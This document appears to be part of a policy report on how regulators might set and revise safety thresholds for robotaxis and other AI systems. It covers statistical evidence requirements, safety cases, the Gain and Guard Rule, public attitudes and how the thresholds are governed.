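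*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they match the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. With no deaths, they would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour would require three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft more than 340 years of continuous flying.

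A fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail such a test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its death rate was 20% below the human rate, and 215 billion miles to show that it was 5% below.

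Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human rate as known. Kalra and Paddock point out that one year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, that many injuries and crashes go unreported, and that human driving changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles, but not all with the same software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that any software update or change in the cars' surroundings could invalidate earlier experience.

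The rule of three also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A robotaxi company that never contacts passengers after minor collisions could report no injuries even if some passengers were hurt.

The observations must also be independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* covers children who received the same dental treatment several times. A child who tolerates it once will probably tolerate it again, so upper limits on the rate of harm were calculated for several possible degrees of correlation. Suppose 1,000 children each have three treatments without harm. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 treatments if all 3,000 are independent, but 3 in 1,000 if each child always reacts the same way.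 Similarly, 3,000 software tests on variations of one street scene are correlated, so the upper limit is higher than it would be for 3,000 independent tests.

An upper limit is also not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make them look more common than they are. Similarly, a fleet that has driven few miles will have a high upper limit no matter how safe it is.

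### When few people are left to compare

If the anchor is current human performance, the city has to compare two crash counts. The uncertainty in the ratio of the two rates depends on both. For a robotaxi crashes and b human crashes,

standard error of the log rate ratio = √(1/a + 1/b)

The 95% interval runs from the estimated ratio divided by a factor to the estimated ratio multiplied by the same factor. That factor is e raised to the power of 1.96 times the standard error. With 40 robotaxi crashes and 400 human ones, the standard error is √(1/40 + 1/400) = 0.166 and the factor is 1.38.

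Only the amount of human driving changes in the table. The robotaxis have 40 crashes in 20 million miles, a rate of 2.0 per million miles, and people have a rate of 4.0, so the estimated ratio is always 0.5.

| Human crashes | Human miles | Factor | 95% interval for the ratio | Shows a ratio below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 million | 1.38 | 0.36 to 0.69 | Yes |
| 100 | 25 million | 1.44 | 0.35 to 0.72 | Yes |
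| 40 | 10 million | 1.55 | 0.32 to 0.78 | Yes |
| 10 | 2.5 million | 2.0 | 0.25 to 1.00 | No |
| 4 | 1 million | 2.8 | 0.18 to 1.40 | No |

The fleet passes in the first three rows and fails in the last two, although the driving is the same in every row. More robotaxi miles can't fully compensate for having few human crashes in the data. With only 10 human crashes, the factor would still be about 1.86 after unlimited robotaxi miles, and the upper end of the interval would be 0.93.

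The result of the formula depends mostly on the smaller count, so extra human data soon adds little. In Waymo's calculation with airbag crashes, increasing the human sample beyond 100 million miles barely narrowed the interval. A city therefore doesn't need to preserve billions of miles of human driving, but it has to act before the human count becomes the smaller one. For counts as low as those in the last two rows, it should use exact methods, as Waymo does, because the formula is an approximation.

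### Evidence that can stand in for rare harms

Regulators can't wait the billions of miles it would take to learn whether a self-driving fleet kills too many people, so they have to judge that risk partly from more frequent events, such as injuries. In 2013, the United States had about 70 reported traffic injuries for every traffic death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries, compared with 11 billion for deaths.

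This shortcut assumes that deaths fall in proportion to injuries. Suppose human drivers in the example city have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and one for every 400 injury crashes. A fleet with a quarter as many injury crashes per mile would have one fatal crash per 400 million miles if the proportion stayed the same. But if one in 80 of its injury crashes were fatal, it would have one fatal crash per 80 million miles, a higher rate than the human drivers had.

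The proportion can change because software avoids some kinds of crash better than others. Front-to-rear collisions make up about a sixth of the injury crashes that Waymo would expect from human drivers, but about half of those its cars had. The change seems favourable in Waymo's case, since its serious-injury crashes fell by more than its injury crashes overall, but it might not be for another company.

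Near misses, such as hard braking or passing too close to a cyclist, are even more frequent. But a cautious robotaxi may brake hard without being close to a crash, and one with fast reactions may follow another car more safely than a person could at the same distance. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, recommends that indicators of major-accident risk be causally linked to that risk. It also suggests attaching a specific action to an indicator, such as making an improvement.

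Simulations and staged scenarios let engineers repeat a rare danger thousands of times without hurting anybody. They are most useful for dangers engineers already know about, and their results depend on how realistically the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave.

A regulator should trust any of these proxies only after seeing evidence that it has predicted the real harm, both in AI systems and among people. For example, a robotaxi company could use simulation to forecast injury crashes and publish the forecast before its fleet enters a new district. If it forecast 20 crashes and the fleet had 40, the regulator should stop relying on the simulator until someone found out why. The regulator should repeat the check because companies can design their systems to score well on a proxy. Robotaxis tuned to avoid hard braking might appear to have fewer near misses but have more collisions.

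Kalra and Paddock doubt that even these methods can establish safety before launch, and suggest that pilot studies may be essential. A pilot puts the public at risk while the evidence is still incomplete. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a critic who argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as driverless-car testing has caused. But researchers decide whether to stop a drug trial by comparing deaths in the treatment group with deaths in the control group, not just by whether participants die.

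A robotaxi pilot in a city with few human drivers has no such control group, so it needs a stopping rule based on a fixed number of crashes. The example city could suspend a pilot after five injury crashes in the first 500,000 miles. A fleet exactly at the limit of 3.2 per million miles would have five or more only about 2% of the time.

### Building a safety case

Safety cases are particularly useful when no single test is enough. The UN rules on automated driving require them, as does UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. UL, the American safety organisation that publishes the standard, describes a safety case as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that covers the vehicle and everything else contributing to its safety. According to UL (2023), the standard sets no minimum number of test miles. The company has to argue that its mix of analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and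 road tests is good enough for the first vehicle, and again for every software update.

Suppose a company wants to keep operating in the example city after nearly everyone has stopped driving. The core of its safety case might be as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the streets it serves, with its present software, the fleet causes no more than 3.2 injury crashes per million miles. |
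| Reason for the anchor | The limit is 80% of the 4.0 that the city measured when people did nearly all the driving. Those who still drive are too few and too unrepresentative to provide a new rate. |
| Evidence | The fleet had 40 injury crashes in 20 million miles, a rate of 2.0 with an upper limit of 2.7. Scenario tests cover rarer dangers. |
| Assumptions | The company learns of every injury crash. The software and streets stay much the same. Human drivers would not have become much safer. |
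| Observations that would void the case | The fleet has 17 or more injury crashes in a block of 5 million miles, an audit finds unreported injuries, or the company changes the software or streets without new tests. |

The company can calculate how wrong the last of those assumptions could be without changing the conclusion. An upper limit of 2.7 is 80% of 3.4, so the fleet would still be at least 20% safer than people as long as the human rate would not have fallen below 3.4. If human drivers had improved by 2% a year, their rate would have taken about eight years to fall that far. After that, the company would need stronger evidence to claim a 20% improvement over present-day human driving.

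The table does not cover deaths. Even if the fleet had none in 20 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 15 per 100 million miles, compared with about one for human drivers. Any claim about deaths would therefore have to rest on proxies, and the company should say so in its safety case.

UL 4600 requires companies to use safety performance indicators to connect claims like these to what happens on the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator compares a measured value with a limit to detect whether a safety measure planned during design is failing in use. The count of 17 crashes is one such limit. A fleet that still had a rate of 2.0 would reach it in about 3% of blocks, while one that had deteriorated to 4.0 would reach it in about 78%. At 50 million miles a year, or ten blocks, the city should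 expect a false alarm about once every four years. A lower limit would catch deterioration sooner but cause more false alarms.

Waymo uses a safety case to argue that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Waymo divides hazards into layers, each with its own acceptance criteria, and separately assesses whether the argument and evidence are credible. Confidence is then supposed to grow with experience. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo monitors the cars after approval to check whether they still meet the measures the approval relied on.

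Waymo decides whether each version of its software is safe enough before releasing it. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers only afterwards, to check whether the process worked. This approach could continue without human drivers, but Waymo would still need to justify its acceptance criteria. Its publications mostly explain its method, so a regulator would also need to see the criteria and the test results.

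Software updates can weaken a safety case gradually. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable arguments for common situations. Its argument for an update includes evidence of no statistically significant degradation from the previous version, along with indicators that stay within preset limits. The lack of a significant degradation is weak evidence on its own. Suppose the old version had 10 injury crashes in 5 million miles and the new one has 16 over the same distance. The rate is 60% higher, but the 95% interval runs from 27% lower to about 250% higher, so the change is not significant. A non-inferiority margin is safer because the company has to rule out a serious decline, which it can't do with too little data.

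### When nobody knows the right answer

A crash is easy to recognise, but nobody may know whether an AI system chose the right supplier or scored a grant application correctly. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposes a way to evaluate such systems without ground truth, meaning a reliable record of the correct answers. The paper gives four reasons why ground truth may be missing. The correct answers may be unknowable, as when a court can't learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. They may also take years to emerge, cost too much to collect, or exist within an organisation that won't collect or share them.

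MARIA estimates marginal risk by comparing the new system with the existing process on properties that evaluators can measure automatically. Evaluators can check whether a system gives the same answer when they repeat or rephrase a question, how well it performs on standard tests, and how it fares against the other system in structured games, such as trying to persuade its opponent.

The method assumes that the existing process is tolerably safe. Chen, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that people often accept a process because it has not caused a major failure or because nothing better is available. If the existing process is poor, a new one can match it and still be poor.

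Lee and colleagues applied this approach to an Australian government pilot. Two people normally score each tender (a supplier's bid for a contract). The pilot replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The developers did not train it on past tenders, because copying old scores would have inflated its agreement with people. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency averaged 2.8% between the AI and a human reviewer, and 3.0% between two human reviewers. Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI reviewer.

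The results are too weak to support that conclusion. If the percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, each represents about six cases, and chance alone could make the AI pairing about 3 percentage points better or worse than the human one. The acceptance limit is also unclear. Lee and colleagues define it as a difference of no more than 5% between the two pairings, but then compare the 2.8% rate directly with that limit. A difference of 5 points would allow inconsistency of 8%, more than two and a half times the human figure. If 5% is instead the limit for the rate, six cases in 200 are too few to show that the AI pairing meets it, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

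The main problem is that agreement with human reviewers does not measure accuracy, and a larger trial would not solve it. Suppose two human reviewers judge 80 of 100 tenders correctly and make the same mistakes on the other 20. An AI reviewer that made the same 20 mistakes would agree with them on all 100 tenders. One that got all 100 right would agree on only 80 and look much less reliable. Agreement could also rise in everyday use if the remaining human saw the AI's assessment first and deferred to it.

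MARIA reports an earlier CSIRO case study of document scoring, which had less favourable results. The AI generally agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and a preliminary analysis suggested that it might favour large suppliers. The lower agreement doesn't show which reviewer was wrong, but the possible bias gives investigators a specific error to look for.

Chen, Ma and colleagues suggest saving expensive checks for critical or high-risk cases where the human and the AI disagree. This is efficient, but it can't find mistakes that both make. An evaluator should also check a random sample of cases on which they agree, and include some test tenders with known faults. The government can keep the original scores and compare them with any outcome that emerges later, such as the discovery that a supplier is fraudulent. The MASAI trial's count of interval cancers could likewise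 reveal a mistake even if every reader had agreed.

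## Choosing an anchor and deciding when to revise it

A company can't start on a safety case until somebody has chosen the anchor for its threshold. Five questions narrow the choice, and a regulator should publish its answers to them, because the threshold may need a new anchor when an answer changes.

1. Can the regulator still measure humans fairly? It needs people who work without AI and resemble those who used to do the task. It also needs enough crashes among them, perhaps 100 if the system is far safer than people and nearly 1,000 if it is close to the limit. If it has all this, current humans are the best anchor, because nobody has to guess how they have changed.
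2. Are past data good enough to project? The regulator needs the old rate, the mileage behind it, the mix of drivers and streets, and a trend from somewhere people still drive. With these it can use past humans, brought up to date. The projection gets weaker with age, because it depends more and more on the assumed trend.
3. Is the harm frequent enough to count? By the rule of three, a fleet needs about a million miles without an injury crash to show that it meets a limit of 3.2 per million. For a limit of 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, it needs 375 million miles without a death, or seven and a half years at 50 million miles a year. If the wait is too long, the limit can still guide the design, but approval has to depend on conduct and on more frequent harms.
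4. Can anyone specify good conduct? A rule can require a car to stop for a school bus, whether or not people still drive. It is much harder to write down how a radiologist recognises a faint tumour, so a hospital would do better to count missed cancers.
5. Is a safer system already available? If it does the same job in the same place, a new system that would take over its work should match it. If the new system would mostly replace people, the human rate is the fairer comparison.

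A regulator who answers no to all five questions has to fall back on a fixed number justified by other risks people accept, and may be unable to check whether a system meets it. Companies that assess whether an AI model could help someone cause an epidemic are close to that position.

Using two anchors is often better than using one. A crash rate can reveal that a fleet drives lawfully but gets hit too often, while a conduct standard can reveal that a fleet with few crashes runs stop signs. For AI models, comparing each release with the last works only if releases are also compared with a fixed point, because small increases in harm add up.

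The example city could also cap a moving threshold, as in "80% of the current human rate or 3.2, whichever is lower". The threshold would then not loosen when cautious drivers stopped driving. But the measured rate varies by chance, so always taking the lower figure makes the rule stricter than the city intended. If people had about 40 injury crashes a year at a true rate of 4.0, the threshold would average about 3.0 instead of 3.2.

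### One robotaxi, five verdicts

Five years after the example city measured its human baseline, a company applies to launch a new robotaxi that causes 3.0 injury crashes per million miles. Whether the robotaxi passes depends on the anchor.

| Anchor | Threshold | Verdict | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who still drive | 5.20 | Pass | Is it 20% safer than today's remaining drivers? |
| Frozen baseline | 3.20 | Pass | Is it 20% safer than the city's drivers were five years ago? |
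| Blended estimate | 2.95 | Fail | Is it 20% safer than people would be today if they still did all the driving? |
| Old rate with 2% yearly improvement | 2.89 | Fail | The same question, without using any data from today's drivers |
| Existing robotaxi | 2.50 | Fail | Is it as safe as the service passengers already have? |

*Thresholds are in injury crashes per million miles. The blended estimate combines the projected old rate with reweighted data from the remaining drivers.*

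The last threshold has no 20% margin because the city chose that margin for replacing human drivers. Applying it to other robotaxis would give a limit of 2.0 and require every new fleet to be 20% safer than the one before it.

Each of the five verdicts is a correct answer to a different question. Which question is most useful depends on how passengers would travel without the new robotaxi. In 10 million miles, it would have 30 injury crashes, compared with 65 for the remaining human drivers and 25 for the existing robotaxis. The new fleet would therefore reduce injuries if more than an eighth of its miles replaced human driving, and increase them if nearly all its passengers came from the existing robotaxis. This assumes that the remaining drivers would otherwise keep driving, although some might have switched to the existing robotaxis.

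The table also uses 3.0 as the robotaxi's true rate, which nobody would know. If a trial produced 60 crashes in 20 million miles, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.9. The company would pass only the first of the five tests if it had to prove that its robotaxi met the limit, but it would pass all five if the city had to prove that the robotaxi exceeded it. More data would hardly help, because a fleet with a true rate of 3.0 would need to drive about 600 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate was below 3.2. That is as much as everyone in the city drives in six years. The city should therefore decide who has to prove what before it sees any results.

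Based on the five questions, the example city should use the blended limit of 2.95 where people still drive, 2.5 where the existing robotaxis operate, and a conduct standard everywhere. The new robotaxi slightly exceeds the 2.95 limit. The city could defend a restricted trial in districts where most people still drive, because the trial would probably prevent injuries while the company improved its software.

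### The Gain and Guard Rule

Some campaigners want a much stricter multiple of human performance. Families for Safe Streets is an American organisation founded by people whose relatives died or suffered serious injuries in traffic crashes. In June 2026 it proposed the Gain and Guard Rule, which has two parts. According to Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always*, an automated vehicle must meet both before full commercial deployment:

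- Gain: its rates of deaths, injuries and crashes must be at least ten times lower than those of human drivers, averaged over all the conditions in which it may operate and weighted by exposure.
- Guard: none of those rates may be higher than the human rate in any single operating environment, such as a type of road or weather.

For injury crashes in the example city, Gain limits the average rate to 0.4 per million miles, and Guard limits the rate in each environment to the human rate there. Suppose a fleet does 2% of its driving in snow, where people cause 8 injury crashes per million miles, and the rest in conditions where they cause 4. Gain's limit is then about 0.41. If the fleet causes 0.2 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and 10 in snow, it averages 0.40, so it meets Gain but fails Guard, because it is more dangerous in snow than human drivers are.

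A fleet that meets Gain can fail Guard only in environments where people would have had less than a tenth of the total crashes. If it matched the human rate in an environment with a larger share, those crashes alone would put it over the Gain limit. Guard therefore matters only where there is the least data, which makes it hard to enforce.

In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group's policy counsel, Marco Conner, calls the rule "a floor, not a ceiling" and wants it to rise towards 100 times safer than human driving. Conner argues that matching human drivers would preserve the harm that regulators should be trying to eliminate, and notes that commercial aviation is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile.

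Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework, reviews it in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026). He thinks a standard is about right if some systems can meet it and others can't, and argues that Waymo already meets this one. That is true for serious-injury crashes, where a 94% reduction means about 17 times fewer. But the rule also covers all injury crashes, and Waymo's 82% reduction in those means only about 5.6 times fewer. Streetsblog SF's *U.S. Should Scale Autonomous Vehicles Thoughtfully, Not Slam the Brakes* (2026) cites IIHS results showing only about three times fewer police-reported crashes and five times fewer injury crashes. By these figures, Waymo does not yet meet the whole rule. Miller's test also adds a second anchor, because it judges the standard by what existing AI systems can do.

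As human driving disappears, the rule drifts, as does any threshold tied to current human performance. If mostly risky drivers remain and their rate is 6.5, the Gain limit loosens from 0.40 to 0.65. The tenfold requirement keeps the damage small. Robotaxis at 0.65 would cause about 46 injury crashes on the 71 million miles they took over, where cautious drivers had caused 214. Guard has no tenfold requirement, so in an environment where only the worst drivers are left, it would let a robotaxi be as dangerous as they are.

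Guard also becomes impossible to check for rare harms. If people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Showing this separately in each of ten operating environments would take about 3 billion miles. Miller adds that the problem gets worse as vehicles become safer, since there are fewer deaths to count. A regulator might ban a good system after one unlucky crash in a small district, or dismiss a real danger there as chance.

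Readers of Changing Lanes asked whether the human baseline is fixed at its 2026 level or changes over time. Only a fixed baseline would still work after people stop driving, because a changing one would have no human rate to follow. In the example city, the 2026 baseline would turn Gain into a fixed limit of 0.4, which could later fall to 0.04 if the city adopted the hundredfold goal.

One reader worried that a moving target might lead robotaxi companies to oppose safer junctions, because these would lower the human crash rate and tighten the limit. That would happen only if the junctions helped human drivers more than robotaxis. The reader's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that a city that had already made human driving extremely safe might shut out every robotaxi, because none could be ten times safer.

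Miller would repair Guard by judging each environment by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and unlawful driving instead of deaths. States would agree in advance on a common list of environments and on how much data each needs before its results count. The framework already includes escalating penalties for persistent violations such as passing stopped school buses, even if nobody gets hurt. Counting violations needs no human baseline, so it would still work in a city without human drivers. Such a city could compare injuries, crashes and claims with human rates only if it had set those rates beforehand.

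### What people expect and what delay costs

One commenter on Miller's review called ten an arbitrary "large round number", but surveys suggest people want much more than a small improvement. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) found that most American drivers in an online survey wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed their own driving to be before they would ride in one, buy one or allow them on public roads.

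*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 people. In the first, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did. In the example city, that would mean 1.4 injury crashes per million miles instead of 4.0. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. These percentages are uncertain because some respondents may have misread the scale, but a second study with simpler wording gave similar results.

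In their third study, Shariff and colleagues tested whether people demand so much because they overrate themselves. They told half the participants that most people wrongly believe they are better than average. Those participants rated their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile on average instead of the 73rd. They also became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but not measurably less demanding of self-driving cars. A regulator therefore can't dismiss the public's strictness towards machines as simple overconfidence.

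But the surveys are weak evidence for any particular number, because the choices were hypothetical and attitudes may change with experience. Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* that 71% of Americans would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Of those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. Some of that difference must come from enthusiasts trying new services first.

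Public acceptance also doesn't determine what is right. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) notes that people may accept a technology because they lack information or alternatives, and that a risk can be low overall but fall entirely on workers or vulnerable users.

Strict thresholds also do harm if they keep people driving. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the argument of *The Enemy of Good* with two futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction always saved more lives in the long run.

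The result depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If a company could improve its software just as quickly in simulation or a small trial, waiting would do less harm. Nidhi Kalra, one of the two researchers, also warns that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thinks the right threshold is "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said this had no influence on the work.

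Suppose the example city makes a fleet with a rate of 1.0 injury crashes per million miles wait a year, until it reaches 0.4. As with the one-year ban over stop signs, people driving the fleet's 50 million miles that year would have 150 more injury crashes than the fleet would have had. The improved fleet would have 30 fewer crashes a year than the original, so it would take five years to make up for the extra 150. If the fleet would have reached 0.4 in service anyway, the delay would never make up for them.

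That calculation assumes that robotaxis replace human driving. Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg, doubts claims that regulations that delay robotaxis are in effect killing people. Such claims are much weaker where passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or the company isn't ready to expand.

Families for Safe Streets would allow supervised pilots before a vehicle is ten times safer than people, which would reduce what is lost through delay. The framework suggests pilot thresholds of two and four times safer, or rates of 2.0 and 1.0 in the example city. The fleet with a rate of 1.0 could therefore start carrying passengers, and how much is lost by waiting for the tenfold threshold would depend on how large the pilots could become. The new robotaxi with a rate of 3.0 would not qualify for either stage, even though it is 25% safer than the city's drivers were when the city measured them.

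Miller defends the tenfold standard partly on political grounds, because many people already oppose robotaxis and a serious failure could set the technology back for years. A reader replies that these opponents will always ask for more, so conceding a strict standard in advance gains nothing, but nobody has tested either prediction.

### Who decides what is reasonable

European lawmakers also argued about how far companies should have to reduce risk. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education. The European Commission's 2021 draft required companies to reduce these systems' risks "as far as possible" and to judge what remained "acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argue that "as far as possible" is unworkable because a company can nearly always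 add one more precaution.

They base this on medical devices, where the Commission had interpreted the same phrase as ruling out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices said they were unsure when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. In practice, certifiers accepted "state of the art" measures as proof of compliance. "State of the art" seems to have meant little more than good industry practice, so certifiers were comparing devices with other companies' products, even though the rule sounded absolute.

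Fraser and Bello y Villarino would judge risk by reasonableness instead, using four factors from negligence law: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions cost, and how much they would reduce the system's usefulness. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. They suggest the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, which can require spending on precautions to exceed their benefits by a wider margin as the risk increases. Even a system with every reasonable precaution should stay off the market if the remaining risk is too high for its benefits.

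In the example city, a regulator using this approach would ask what it would cost to bring the new robotaxi from 3.0 down to 2.5, which the existing fleet shows is achievable. If the difference came from a sensor that the company could easily afford, 3.0 would be unreasonable, even if it met a limit of 3.2. This approach doesn't require a comparison with human drivers, but somebody has to decide how to weigh injuries, money and convenience against one another.

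People disagree about who should decide. Companies know their systems best, but they gain from resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also doubt that technical standards bodies should decide, because industry insiders dominate these bodies, which have little experience with human rights. Courts have the constitutional authority, though critics question their ability to weigh trade-offs in complex systems. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommend guidance from regulators with political legitimacy, developed with the people the systems affect.

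The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and still requires the remaining risk to be judged acceptable. But van Lier and colleagues point out that it doesn't fully specify the principles for that judgement.

For robotaxis, Families for Safe Streets' *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026) rejects the American practice of letting vehicle makers certify their own safety. Its framework has five stages, from simulation to full deployment, and regulators decide when a company may move to the next one. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report that three in four of the 8,567 American adults they surveyed in early 2026 said communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were far more comfortable with the cars than those who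 had not, but were just as likely to want communities to have a say.

These objections are reasons to divide the work. Elected officials should choose the anchor and the margin, because these choices determine how much harm is acceptable and who bears it. An independent technical office should measure the baseline and calculate the threshold, and companies should supply evidence that they meet it. This arrangement prevents a company from changing the acceptable level of harm by adjusting a calculation, though it doesn't guarantee good decisions.

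### A model revision rule

Van Lier and colleagues argue that any judgement that a risk is acceptable must remain open to change. They give the example of playgrounds that met their safety standards until hotter summers made the equipment hot enough to burn children. The example city could write the following rule into its law.

1. The limit is 2.95 injury crashes per million miles, which is 80% of an estimated human rate of 3.69. The city publishes the data, the method and the confidence interval with the limit.
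2. A road-safety office that reports to the elected council owns the limit. Robotaxi companies must give it their data and may comment on its proposals, but they have no vote and no control over its budget.
3. The office reviews the limit every three years. If it misses the deadline, the limit falls by 2% for each year of delay.
4. The office starts an early review if human drivers have fewer than 40 injury crashes in a year, if any group's share of human mileage has changed by 10 percentage points since the last review, if the reweighted human rate moves outside the published interval, if total injury crashes in the city rise for two years in a row, or if the definition of an injury crash changes. None of these events changes the limit automatically.
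5. The office may tighten the limit once fleets from at least two companies have each driven 20 million miles and shown that they meet the lower figure. It must give 12 months' notice.
6. Only the council may loosen the limit, by a public vote. It needs evidence that the office made a mistake in setting the limit, or that the limit is causing more injuries than it prevents. A higher crash rate among the remaining drivers is not enough.
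7. A fleet that the city has already approved may continue at its present size under the old limit for two years after a change. The office may extend that period if most of the fleet's passengers would otherwise drive themselves.

The penalty for a late review exists because old numbers tend to stay in use unless someone changes them, as the 1994 heart-valve figures did. General AI models change much faster than cars, so a company or regulator could tie the review to each major release instead of a three-year period.

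The early triggers would have started a review in the example city when cautious drivers' share of human mileage fell from 80% to 70%, long before a threshold tied to the human rate reached 5.2. With the share at 70%, the human rate would have been 4.5, and the threshold would have loosened only from 3.2 to 3.6. These triggers depend on regular mileage data for each group of drivers. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) proposes a federal reporting standard with a public dashboard of crash rates and a detailed database for researchers. That would help with the robotaxi data, but the city would still have to survey its human drivers.

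The rule makes loosening the limit harder than tightening it because companies have a strong interest in looser limits, and the people a looser limit would hurt are harder to organise. The office needs evidence from two companies before it tightens the limit, so that the safest company can't set a standard that only it can meet. The city's limit could still be too strict, so evidence that it keeps people in more dangerous cars is grounds for loosening it.

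How the city should treat existing fleets also depends on what would replace them. Suppose it tightens its limit to 2.0 injury crashes per million miles, and an approved fleet with a rate of 2.9 drives 20 million miles a year. If the fleet continues, it will have 18 more injury crashes a year than the new limit would allow. If the city withdrew it and its passengers drove themselves at the remaining drivers' rate of 6.5, there would be 72 more crashes a year than if it had stayed. If they switched to a fleet with a rate of 2.0 instead, there would be 18 fewer.
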